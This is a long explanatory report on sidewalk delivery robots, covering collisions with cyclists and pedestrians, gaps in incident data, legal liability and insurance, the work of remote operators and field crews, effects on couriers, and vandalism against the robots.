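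Conor Shannon, a 32-year-old actuary, was cycling home in Jersey City on 22 October 2025 when an Avride robot entered the bike lane in front of him. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle, according to Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that the robot pulled directly into his path, then tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it went on. In Austin, a cyclist is suing Avride for $250,000, alleging that a robot negligently crossed his path, according to Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride Inc. Over Collision With Autonomous Robot* (2025).

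Legislators try to keep collisions mild by limiting speed and weight. A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 11 miles an hour, Serve's top speed, it carries about 13 times the energy it would at San Francisco's limit of 3 miles an hour.

| What is moving | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 80-pound robot (Starship) | 4 mph | 60 joules |
| 150-pound robot (Avride) | 5 mph | 170 joules |
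| Robot of the same weight at San Francisco's limit | 3 mph | 60 joules |
| Robot of the same weight at Serve's top speed | 11 mph | 820 joules |
| Heaviest robot Pennsylvania allows, at its sidewalk limit | 12 mph | 3,600 joules |
| Cyclist and bicycle weighing 200 pounds | 12 mph | 1,300 joules |

These limits make sense for a collision like Perez's, although a slow robot can still trip a 73-year-old. They do much less for a cyclist like Shannon, who needed the robot to stay out of the lane. Avride's robots travel at no more than 5 miles an hour, so most of the energy in his crash probably came from his own speed.

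At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn, Estonia's capital, entered a crosswalk against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's energy hardly mattered, because the injuries came from the braking. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, and routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. This explains why the software might have misread the light, though illuminated advertisements are not rare near city crossings. Starship's account doesn't explain why the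 robot crossed when its reading was unreliable, or whether a remote operator had checked the signal.

In May 2026, an Avride robot entered a Philadelphia crosswalk against the signal and collided with a truck, the Miami Herald reported. The crash damaged only the robot's wheel.

### A train and two bus shelters

Some of the best-known crashes injured nobody. On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Coco robot stopped on a railroad crossing in Miami and sat there for about 15 minutes until a passenger train destroyed it. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics Delivery Robot Reportedly Became Stuck on Railroad Tracks* (2026). The man who filmed the crash said an Uber Eats courier had contacted Coco before the train arrived, according to Fox Business' *Video captures train smashing into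 food delivery robot* (2026). American railroad crossings have signs with an emergency number for reporting obstructions like this, but it is unclear whether anyone at Coco called the railroad.

In Chicago, a Serve robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter in West Town on March 22, 2026, and a Coco robot hit another shelter in Lincoln Park two days later. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), on the website of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, gives both companies' explanations.

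Serve's Ali Kashani said that three sensors had failed at the same time. He described Serve's design as "Swiss cheese", in which each layer of sensing has holes that another layer usually covers. This works well if the layers fail independently. Three sensors that each missed an obstacle once in a thousand times would then all miss it only once in a billion. But clean glass is hard for both cameras and laser sensors to detect because light passes through it, so they are likely to fail together. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, noted that winter dirt makes a shelter easier for robots to detect and that rain can wash it off. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound does not pass through glass as light does.

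Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. The fix was quick and reasonable, but it relies on the robots locating the shelters. Shop windows and glass doors could presumably cause the same problem.

In Coco's crash the glass was again hard to see, but a remote operator also chose to avoid one of the shelter's posts by driving through the shelter. Coco's robots caused a different problem that summer, when the cluster described earlier filled a sidewalk. Residents complained in response about sidewalk traffic jams more generally, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Testing one robot at a time would be unlikely to reveal this kind of crowding.

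### Are these incidents many or few?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often the robots cause harm, because that requires counts of both incidents and trips. After the West Town crash, Serve said that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Six months earlier, one of its robots had collided with Mark Chaney's mobility scooter and Serve had accepted fault, so the company evidently doesn't classify that collision as serious.

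The success rates that companies publish don't help much either. Serve reported a success rate above 99% for more than 17,000 deliveries in Glendale, according to Particle.news' *Serve’s Sidewalk Robots Spread Across L.A. as Glendale Weighs a Pause*. At that rate, up to about 170 deliveries could have failed. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* gives a "completion rate" of 99.8% for more than 100,000 Serve deliveries, which leaves about 200 incomplete.

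A completion rate measures whether the food arrived, so it leaves out harm done along the way. The Jersey City robot kept going after the crash, and if it reached its customer, that trip would count as a success. A trip in which a robot forced ten people off the sidewalk would also count as a success if the food arrived. The Miami robot's destruction would not count as a failure, because the robot wasn't making a delivery.

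Good trip counts exist for some places. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). But an Avride spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company had no publicly available data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026).

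One report gives both the number of incidents and the number of trips. The Urbanism Next Center at the University of Oregon reviewed pilots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit and San Jose and found no reported pedestrian safety incidents in 3,000 completed trips, according to Cities Today. This is encouraging, but 3,000 trips is a small sample. If one trip in a thousand caused an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The result therefore makes rates much above one in a thousand unlikely, but even at one in a thousand, Ohio State would have had about 235 incidents in a year.

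Researchers who watch the robots find conflicts that never reach a company's statistics. Han and colleagues summarize two such studies. Gehrke and colleagues found that robots on a US campus were convenient for deliveries but got in people's way and created potentially unsafe conditions, especially for cyclists. In Pittsburgh, Weinberg and colleagues saw stuck robots blocking part of the sidewalk and dogs barking or lunging at passing robots. These studies are more useful for identifying the kinds of trouble to expect than for estimating how often robots injure people. The concern about cyclists seems justified, given the crashes in Austin and Jersey City.

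Cities and states could collect the missing figures, and a few do. San Francisco requires monthly incident reports from anyone who tests robots there. Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents to PennDOT within 24 hours. No federal agency appears to require anything similar. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested contacting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which says that a slow robot used mostly on sidewalks is not a motor vehicle under its statute and refers complaints to state and local authorities.

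In April 2026 an Avride robot bumped into a bystander, Li Gordon-Washington, from behind on a Philadelphia street corner and drove at her once or twice more, leaving a scratch. She spent about half a day making perhaps ten phone calls. The person she reached at Uber did not seem to know the robots were in the city. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars there but not the robots.

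Avride reported the incident to PennDOT, so the state's system worked, though Gordon-Washington couldn't see that. PennDOT told The Inquirer that it was the first incident officially reported in Pennsylvania under a law passed in 2020. The robots may have caused little harm for more than five years, but Gordon-Washington suspects that people do not report incidents. She had not known that PennDOT takes complaints by email.

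In Chicago, an online petition against the robots had collected more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field by May 2026, when about 100 robots were operating there. The people who filled it in were mostly opponents of the robots, and nobody seems to have checked the entries, so they can't show how often incidents happen. They do suggest that official figures miss many incidents. In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to its 311 line, which should eventually produce better evidence.

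Several organizations keep public registers of incidents, but these mostly repeat the news. The Machine Record's entry on Tallinn rests entirely on press reports. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a monitor that collects incidents automatically. A filmed crash is therefore much more likely to enter the record than an unfilmed one. The Miami video reached Congress, and Patronis (2026), a Florida congressman, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board that he could imagine a far more severe collision. Lassen (2026) observed in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* that most viewers had joked about the video. Perez's case involved an injured person rather than a destroyed machine, but the public learned of it only months later, after reporters requested police files.

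### Who answers for one injury

Shannon's crash in Jersey City involved an operating company, possibly a remote operator, a delivery app, perhaps a restaurant, and a city that had allowed the robots. As of mid-May 2026, his lawyer, Adam Lederman, had not filed suit but intended to sue Uber and Avride.

Avride makes the robot and runs it, so it is the obvious defendant. An injured person can argue negligence, that the company did not take reasonable care. The other main argument is strict product liability, which requires proof that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Perez's lawyers have argued both against Starship, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). They also allege that the robot broke traffic law by failing to yield to a pedestrian. That may be easiest to prove, since a jury doesn't need to understand the software to decide who should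 have yielded.

Avride holds most of the evidence. Shannon lost consciousness and left in an ambulance, so he could not scan the QR code that Avride puts on its robots. Without Ahern's photographs, he might have struggled to show which machine he hit. Lederman expects to learn more in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. He believes the evidence will show that Avride needs data from the public to make its robots safer.

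Delay also helps the company. Perez's suit became public in July 2026, almost three years after her injury. Arizona generally gives an injured person two years to sue, so Starship may argue that she sued too late.

A company can also blame the injured person, and most states reduce compensation in proportion to their share of the fault. Laws that treat robots as pedestrians could help companies do this. In Virginia or Pennsylvania, a company whose robot was in a crosswalk could argue that an injured cyclist should have yielded to it. The argument would fail if the robot had left the curb too suddenly for anyone to stop, but a cyclist with a head injury may not remember enough to say so.

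The remote operator may have made the mistake. Arizona requires the company to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take physical control. Perez's complaint names both Starship and an unidentified remote operator, and alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backward into her. Her lawyers can't know which, and suing both makes it harder for Starship to escape liability by shifting the blame. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the operator is unlikely to pay personally. This is less certain if another firm employs the operator.

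Uber sent out the robots in Shannon's case under its own name, and it has far more money than Avride. It can argue that it only matched an order with a carrier. Virginia's original law seems to have exempted firms in that position, but elsewhere their liability is mostly unsettled. An app's customers may also have accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration. Shannon said he had never had a robot deliver to him, but if he has ever used Uber for anything else, the company might try to rely on those terms.

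The restaurant has the weakest connection to the harm. Its staff load the food but don't control the route, so it would probably answer only for its own mistakes.

Suing the city is possible but difficult, because American governments generally have some immunity for policy decisions such as whether to approve a pilot. That immunity might not cover a badly maintained sidewalk. Some cities, including San Francisco, also require the company to indemnify them, which means covering claims made against the city. This moves the cost from taxpayers to the company but gives the injured person no new legal rights.

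Perez was working when the robot hit her, so workers' compensation may have covered some of her costs regardless of fault. Shannon was on his way home, so he probably had no such coverage.

Police have played a small part so far. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before police arrived. Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, said that leaving might be an offense. Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. Moving out of the road was sensible, but a person who did the same would then be expected to give a name. A robot could do that too if its operator spoke through it. Police had not yet established what happened. A traffic fine would do little to deter a company of Starship's size, and PennDOT's power to suspend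 a company that breaks the reporting rules is probably a stronger deterrent.

### Does the blame fall on the remote operator?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure in an automated system that they had little control over. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

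In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, the city where Perez was hurt. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Delivery robots fit this pattern only in part so far. Coco's account of its Chicago crash comes closest. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations, said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction" and pointed to the operator's judgment as well as the muted light. Coco responded with more training and a clearer rule that its robots should never go through bus shelters. The company could also have marked the shelters as forbidden on its maps, so that an operator could not steer through one by mistake. Serve changed its software after a very similar crash. By retraining, Coco treated the operator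 as the part that failed, though it did not name the person or announce any punishment.

Most of the other explanations do not blame a person. Starship blamed lights in Tallinn, and its operations head, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that "exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Coco blamed hardware in Miami. Avride told The Inquirer that its robot was already completing a turn when it touched Gordon-Washington. Serve accepted responsibility for the West Town crash, and Kashani said "we own it", but the company also bought an advertisement on the repaired shelter in which the robot apologized for the "dramatic entrance". Blaming circumstances or a cartoon version of the machine is kinder to workers than blaming them, and it protects the company about as well.

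The law could change this. Estonia treats the remote operator of a car as its driver, who is fully responsible for the vehicle, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. When a remotely driven taxi collided with another car in Tallinn, police said the operator had stopped at a red light and then driven on through the junction. The taxi company said its systems had worked normally. Treating the operator as the driver is fair enough when one person is steering one car. Applying that rule to someone who watches many delivery robots and takes over for a few seconds at a time would create the situation Elish described.

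### If the company cannot pay

Virginia and Pennsylvania require at least $100,000 of insurance, which looks small beside these cases. The Austin cyclist is asking for two and a half times as much. If nine bus passengers shared $100,000, each would get about $11,000, which might not cover treatment for a broken hip in an American hospital. Large companies may well carry more than the minimum, but a small operator that buys only what the law requires could leave most of a serious claim uninsured.

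Payment of the uninsured part depends on the company staying in business, which is uncertain in an industry that spends far more than it earns. In an American bankruptcy, lawsuits against the company normally stop while the court sorts out its debts. Injured people usually rank behind lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property, and might recover a small fraction of what they are owed. A buyer can often take over the robots and software without the old claims. The company's promise to indemnify the city would also lose most of its value.

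Insurance should still be available after the company is gone, and courts often let an injured person continue a suit to collect from the insurer. But coverage depends on the type of policy. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the claim comes years later. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made while it is in force or during a paid extension. Perez took about twice as long to sue as Serve's mid-2026 cash would have lasted.

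Cities and states could deal with this cheaply through permit conditions that require occurrence insurance policies and raise the minimum coverage as the fleet grows. The conditions could also require a failing company to preserve its recordings of any collision, because an injured person still has to prove what the robot did, even when there is a valid policy to claim on.

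## How much of the work is still done by people?

A person injured by a robot who gets its recordings may still have to find out whether software or a remote operator was driving. Control can switch between the two several times in one delivery. The amount of human supervision also varies by company, and firms call a robot autonomous whether somebody watches it the whole way or only looks at it when it gets stuck.

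### From remote driving to supervised autonomy

Coco began with full teleoperation. Marketplace (2023) described Coco employees working from home and guiding robots through dense neighborhoods with Xbox controllers. Zach Rash, the chief executive, contrasted this approach with that of rivals that had their engineers work on full autonomy first. He told Asplund in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics* that a company needs a large fleet with real customers to collect the data that improves the software.

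Remote driving made Coco's robots useful from the first day, but it saves little labor because a person steering one robot is busy for about as long as a courier would be.

In supervised autonomy, the software drives while a remote operator oversees several robots and takes over when necessary. Serve Robotics calls its version Level 4, a term from the scale that Pasadena's staff used in their proposed rules. The company says in its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, that Level 4 robots "can operate without humans in the loop for periods of time" in their intended environments.

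Serve decides which environments its Level 4 rating covers. If it leaves out street crossings, a robot that needs a person at every crossing can still be Level 4 on the blocks in between. Serve lists crossings among the places where its supervisors help. The rating therefore describes how the robot drives on the easier stretches, and a city would have to ask how much of a typical trip they cover.

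In a filing from around the start of 2024, Serve estimated that its robots could navigate more than 80% of their environment on their own, and that one supervisor could monitor up to four moving robots. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), a study of the economics of robot navigation, reproduces the filing. In the matching passage of the 2025 report, Serve gives neither number and writes only that one supervisor can oversee multiple deliveries at once.

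In Chicago, a human always monitors Coco's robots, while Serve's largely drive themselves and people step in when necessary, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). The difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because Serve's supervisors also monitor the fleet by video and Coco wants each operator to watch several robots.

The companies differ more clearly on whether to trust the operator or the robot. Serve argues that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. If a Serve supervisor steers a robot towards a collision, the robot is supposed to override the command and stop. Coco's crash in Lincoln Park, where an operator chose to drive through a bus shelter, supports Serve's argument. But a Serve robot had smashed a shelter two days earlier when its sensors failed,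 so it is hard to say which approach is safer.

### What happens in an intervention

If a construction fence blocks the sidewalk and a robot's software finds no acceptable path, the robot stops and sends a request for help. Crossings and vandalism can also trigger requests. The Miami Herald reported that Serve's robots call a remote pilot or a "robot wrangler" on the ground when they are stuck or under attack.

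The request goes to a remote operator, who opens the robot's video feed. Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery*, a short, thin summary, seems to contain the only public figure for the speed of this step, putting Coco's handover at under 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds, a robot moving at 4 miles an hour covers about 21 inches, and one moving at 11 covers almost five feet. It is much safer for the robot to stop before the handover than during it.

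The operator needs longer than that to understand the scene. Someone who has just helped a robot on another street has to work out where this one is, what is blocking it and who is nearby. *Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying where robot operators direct their attention, notes that badly designed interfaces raise workload and draw attention to the wrong things.

The operator may then approve a detour, steer the robot around the fence or send a field worker to collect it. If the robot gets past the fence, the operator returns control to the software and turns to the next request. If the operator returns control too close to the fence, the robot might stop again and trigger a second request.

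For people on the sidewalk, an intervention lasts from when the robot stops until it moves away. A company that counts only its operator's time at the controls would record a much shorter intervention.

### How many robots can one person cover?

The number of robots per operator depends on how often each robot needs help, how long the help takes and how busy the operator can reasonably be. If a robot needs help *r* times an hour for *t* hours each time, and an operator may be busy for a share *u* of a shift, then

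robots per operator = *u* / (*r* × *t*).

If each robot calls for help four times an hour, each call lasts three minutes, and an operator is busy 60% of the time, one operator can handle 0.6 / (4 × 0.05), or 3 robots. If each robot calls once every two hours, one operator can handle 24.

The table adds the cost of the operator's time for each delivery. The assumed wage is $24 an hour, the figure Kim and colleagues use for robot operators in the United States. The assumed rate is two deliveries an hour for each robot, about the maximum Serve gave in its older filing.

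| Arrangement | Help per robot each hour | Robots per operator | Operator cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote driving | 60 minutes | 1 | $12.00 |
| Four calls an hour | 12 minutes | 3 | $4.00 |
| Coco's aim of ten robots per operator | 3.6 minutes | 10 | $1.20 |
| One call every two hours | 1.5 minutes | 24 | $0.50 |

Serve aims for a total cost of about $1 per delivery. On these assumptions, operator pay alone would use up that dollar unless each operator covered more than 12 robots. The cost per delivery is higher if robots make fewer than two deliveries an hour.

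Serve's older figures fit the formula fairly well. If robots drove themselves for 80% of the time, each would need help for 12 minutes an hour, and four robots would keep a supervisor busy for 48 minutes of every hour. That leaves little slack. (Serve wrote of 80% of the environment, which may not mean 80% of the time.)

The formula uses averages, but several robots can get stuck at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, uses the same arithmetic to estimate that ten robots would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that such averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

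The wait for an operator can be considerable. Suppose 24 robots share one operator and call for help at random times, and the calls vary widely in length around an average of three minutes. More than half of the calls then come while the operator is helping another robot, and the average wait is about three minutes. A robot waiting on a curb ramp can also hold up a wheelchair user.

A shared pool of operators works much better. If ten operators share 240 robots, each has the same workload as before, but only about one call in ten has to wait, and the average wait is a few seconds. This is presumably one reason Coco's software switches operators between orders and even between countries, as Rash described. Pooling helps less when many robots need help at once, for example in a sudden downpour at lunchtime.

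Rash told Asplund that if an operator has ten robots and one stall adds five minutes to all the other deliveries, the product is unusable because the company will be refunding orders.

### What the companies keep to themselves

No operating company appears to publish its intervention rate. Serve's closest figure is its 99.8% completion rate, which includes deliveries that finished only because a person helped. BTW Media, a trade publication, notes that Serve does not disclose how many deliveries need remote help, how many robots each supervisor covers at busy times, or how much operator time a delivery takes.

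Serve reported that, as of January 2024, fewer than 1 in 500 of its deliveries needed a physical rescue, in which someone goes out to the robot. That is impressive next to the 9% to 36% of runs that needed rescue when Kim and colleagues tested seven navigation methods on 100 simulated popcorn deliveries each, with no remote operator to help. The method at 9% barely moved. The comparison is loose, because Serve's software is surely better suited to its own streets and a simulated sidewalk differs from a real one. But some of the gap probably comes from remote operators who solve problems before a rescue is needed.

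By a rough estimate, Serve's operations staff worked almost ten minutes for each hour that a robot was available in late 2025. The company's accounts show 380 employees at the end of that year, about 186 of them (49%) in operations. If they worked 40-hour weeks, they put in about 1,060 hours a day. BTW Media reports that Serve's robots were available for a combined average of 6,676 hours a day in the last quarter.

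Those ten minutes cover the work of mechanics, depot crews and managers as well as remote supervisors, but not of any contractors. A robot counted as available may also just be parked outside a restaurant. The estimate still shows that the human work was far from negligible, even at the company that advertises Level 4.

Without the intervention rate, an outsider can't tell whether the software is improving or the company has only hired more operators. A city can't tell whether a supervisor was watching 3 robots or 15 when one of them hit somebody, or judge whether a claim of Level 4 autonomy justifies lighter rules.

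A company could lower its reported rate of human intervention by leaving out approvals at crossings, avoiding difficult streets or letting its robots wait longer before they call an operator. Cities would learn more from operator minutes per hour of driving, the longest waits for an operator and the largest number of robots that one person covered at lunchtime. Chicago could ask for these numbers in the monthly reports that Coco and Serve already send it.

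### Remote operators and field crews

In the late 2010s, Kiwibot, a smaller rival of Starship on campuses, had operators in Medellín, Colombia, who checked on the robots at waypoints and took control at street crossings. According to press reports, they earned about $2 an hour and intervened every five to ten seconds. People also collected the food from restaurants and brought it to the robots, which covered only about the last 200 meters.

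At two deliveries an hour, an operator who earned $2 an hour and drove a single robot would cost $1 per delivery. A low cost per delivery is therefore poor evidence of good software, because a company can also achieve it by moving the driving to a poorer country.

Only some information about where today's operators work is public. All of Serve's employees at the end of 2025 were in the United States or Canada, but Serve doesn't specify whether it also uses contractors for remote supervision. Coco's advertisement, *Robot Pilot*, invites applicants to enter a "virtual robot cockpit" and accept jobs on a dashboard from anywhere with a good connection. Rash's remark about switching operators between countries concerns the robots they drive, so it doesn't show where the operators live.

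Little is public about operators' working conditions. An operator who covers many robots spends the shift switching between unfamiliar streets, and may be blamed for a decision made in a few seconds. None of Serve's employees belong to a union. In August the company listed "headcount discipline" among its ways to cut costs, according to Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If it applies this to operators before the software improves, each of them will have more robots to watch.

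Coco's delivery specialists prepare, transport, retrieve and maintain robots around the clock, and complete deliveries in person when necessary, according to the company's job advertisement *Robot Delivery Specialist*. Another listing for the same job gives the pay as $21 to $23 an hour, and Coco's *Operations Supervisor* lists $24 to $26 for managing the crews. The hourly wages and set shifts may well suit some people better than courier work, which pays by the trip.

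For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks walking alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Operators in ordinary clothes and face masks followed the robots and used phones and controllers to adjust their routes and speed. Their job included hiding in a nearby building when a customer came out to collect an order, and emerging only if the customer had trouble. Signs at the docking stations nonetheless advertised autonomous driving. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy".

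Both districts were state-supported test areas, so the practice may not be typical of commercial fleets elsewhere. It may not have been constant even there, since a building manager told the researchers that he recognized a "test day" by the young man following the robot, which suggests that the robot went alone on other days. San Francisco's 30-foot rule requires a similar attendant, but there the city knows that a person accompanies the robot.

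### Restaurant staff and passers-by

Robots also move work from couriers to people who don't work for the operating company. A courier walks into the restaurant and picks up the bag, but with a robot, a café owner in Seoul told Cheon and Shin, "I have to take it outside and load it myself." Staff there confirmed arrivals in an app separate from their usual ordering system, split large orders between robots, and got repeated alerts and automated phone calls if they were slow. Some blocked robot orders at busy times. But some owners liked the robots because they had fewer tense encounters with couriers.

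Rash considers the same task simple. He told Asplund that the robot "shows up like a driver" and that restaurants need no training. He is probably right for a restaurant with a few robot orders a day. But at 20 orders a day and two minutes each, the task takes 40 minutes of staff time, mostly during the lunch and dinner rush, and neither the app nor the operating company pays for it.

Restaurants' systems also limit the business. Ali Kashani said on Serve's August call that almost two-thirds of delivery orders in its areas could not go by robot because of difficulties connecting with restaurants. Serve's response is Beacon, a countertop device that avoids the restaurant's own system but gives staff one more thing to watch.

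Passers-by do some of the work unpaid. In 2021, videos from Estonia showed strangers helping delivery robots get moving again in heavy snow, according to *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024). The paper also describes a later field study in which pedestrians cleared obstacles for stuck robots without being asked. However, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) summarizes a study, based on street observation and video, that found quite varied responses to the robots.

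Someone who pushes a delivery robot out of a snowdrift does a small kindness, but also does unpaid work for the company. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) cites a paper whose title, *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care*, describes both aspects. The company may never record this help, which would make the robot look more independent than it is.

An occasional push from a bystander is harmless, but such help is more questionable when designers plan for it. The same 2024 paper proposes that robots seek help playfully, and *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* identifies potential in "leveraging bystander assistance". A company that relied on this help would be using unpaid labor, and people who strained their backs lifting an 80-pound machine would not have an employer's insurance to cover them.

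People who work on the street help the robots more regularly. In Seoul, a cargo driver moved his cart aside at lunchtime because he knew two robots would come by together. Others cleared a path before a robot arrived. Cheon and Shin also noticed that the robots honked at or spoke to people in their way but silently went around dogs, boxes and other robots. The designers seem to have assumed that people would move, which they mostly did. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege".

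### What happens to couriers?

The robots have so far taken too little of the market to affect couriers' earnings nationally. Rash put DoorDash's payments to its drivers at $16 billion a year. Serve's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $3.2 million. Even if all of it would otherwise have gone to couriers, they would have lost less than a thousandth of what DoorDash alone pays in three months.

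Couriers in Seoul were not worried either. They told Cheon and Shin that the robots were slow, had small wheels and couldn't work in the rain, and one said, "we don't see it as a competitor at all." They worked in two districts where the robots had been on trial for at least 18 months. But they were judging the robots they saw, and Coco's and Serve's fleets are growing much larger.

Robots are already replacing couriers on individual orders, since those in Glendale seem mostly to have carried meals that a courier would otherwise have delivered. In a neighborhood full of robots, couriers could lose a noticeable share of their work long before the loss appeared in national figures. The app assigns the orders, and robots suit the short, light ones. Couriers would be left with longer trips and deliveries to upper-floor apartments, and their hourly pay would rise or fall depending on how the app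 pays for those.

Kashani told WBEZ Chicago that Serve hopes to create jobs. In its annual report, the company suggests that cheaper delivery could mean more staff at local businesses, more people running robot networks, and more couriers for the deliveries robots can't make. All of this depends on growth in deliveries. If a courier spends 30 minutes on an order and a robot delivery takes 10 minutes of paid time across all workers, the number of deliveries has to triple before total working hours recover.

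Growth on that scale is possible. Rash estimates that delivery adds about 60% to the price of a restaurant meal, so a large price cut could attract many customers who now collect their own food or cook. Orders in Glendale did not grow much, but that is a weak test because robots have not yet made delivery much cheaper. But Serve describes labor as the largest cost of delivery and designs its technology to reduce it, so it can both save on labor and create jobs only if demand grows very fast.

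The new jobs would also go to different people. A courier who works evenings around another job may not be able to take a fixed depot shift, and a remote operator doesn't have to live in the city where the courier lost work.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to produce. Serve expanded from two Los Angeles neighborhoods in 2023 to 40 in 2026, presumably reaching them at different times. Uber and DoorDash could compare couriers' trips and hourly earnings in each neighborhood before and after the robots arrived, using neighborhoods that did not yet have them as a control. Neither app has an obvious reason to volunteer the comparison, but cities could ask for it in exchange for a permit.

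### Should people know when a person is driving?

A pedestrian who waves a robot through, or shouts at it to stop, has reason to want to know whether a remote operator is watching. An operator might understand a gesture that the software does not, and could answer through a speaker. After an accident, an injured person also needs to know whether to look for an operator's mistake or a software fault.

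There are reasonable objections to a light that shows whether a person or software is controlling the robot. Control may pass back and forth several times on one trip, and a light that kept changing color would confuse more people than it informed. Pedestrians need the same space and caution from the robot in either case. Operators might also get more abuse if people knew that somebody was listening.

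A robot could give a signal only when it matters to somebody nearby. Starship's robots already do something like this when they tell a wheelchair user on a narrow path that a human operator is taking over. Companies could make the same announcement whenever a robot has stopped in someone's way. They could also add a button for contacting the operator, which disabled participants in the Carnegie Mellon study wanted. Someone who pressed it and got no reply would at least know that no operator was responding.

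A company that has people steering its robots for much of the day should not call them autonomous without qualification in its signs and advertising, and having the operator hide in a doorway is misleading. Customers, restaurants and city councils rely on the word "autonomous" when they make decisions. A council that believes the robots drive themselves may allow a larger fleet than it would if it knew how many people were intervening to prevent problems.

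## Why do people attack the robots, and what do the cameras record?

Some passers-by kick the robots, sit on them or try to steal them. The robots' cameras record them and everyone else on the sidewalk.

### What people do to the robots

Most of the documented incidents are minor. In late March 2026, two people in Center City Philadelphia kicked an Uber Eats robot twice and toppled it at the entrance to a parking garage, then set it back on its wheels (Chebanenko, 2026, *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*). About two weeks earlier, somebody sat on one of the robots, and another person wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Police were not investigating the latest incidents, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that vandals could face a charge of criminal mischief.

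Los Angeles has had more serious cases. In January 2023 a driver repeatedly rammed a Serve robot and wedged it into a parking structure, according to an email from a Serve executive to police. The following month two men tried to steal a robot in Hollywood. Coco told police that people occasionally blocked its robots or tried to break into them. 404 Media obtained these emails through a public records request and reported on them in *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*.

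Serve seems to be the only company to have given a public figure for how often people interfere with its robots. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said it happened on less than 1% of 100,000 trips, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026). That means fewer than 1,000 trips, though it is unclear whether the figure includes graffiti. Coco's operations manager called tampering infrequent, and neither executive considered it a notable cost.

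Police records would probably include far fewer incidents, because Serve does not call the police or try to identify the attacker unless a situation is dangerous. No police force appears to publish a count.

Prosecutions are rare, though both men in the Hollywood case were convicted. They depend partly on what the company wants. 404 Media reported that Starship first asked police not to charge a student who had taken one of its robots, then changed its mind, and the student faced a felony charge. The amount of damage matters too. In 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalizing Waymo's driverless cars, and three of the four counts were for damage above $400, according to the District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Kashani said that Serve builds its robots to survive being kicked over, so the damage from many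 kicks would fall well below that amount.

Viral video makes attacks look more common than they are, because people rarely post clips of robots being ignored. If a robot passes 50 people on each trip, Serve's figure implies that fewer than one person in 5,000 does anything to it. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, a study based on walking alongside delivery robots, found that people mostly made way. The nearest thing to tampering it describes is some pedestrians casually opening the lids of robots parked outside restaurants.

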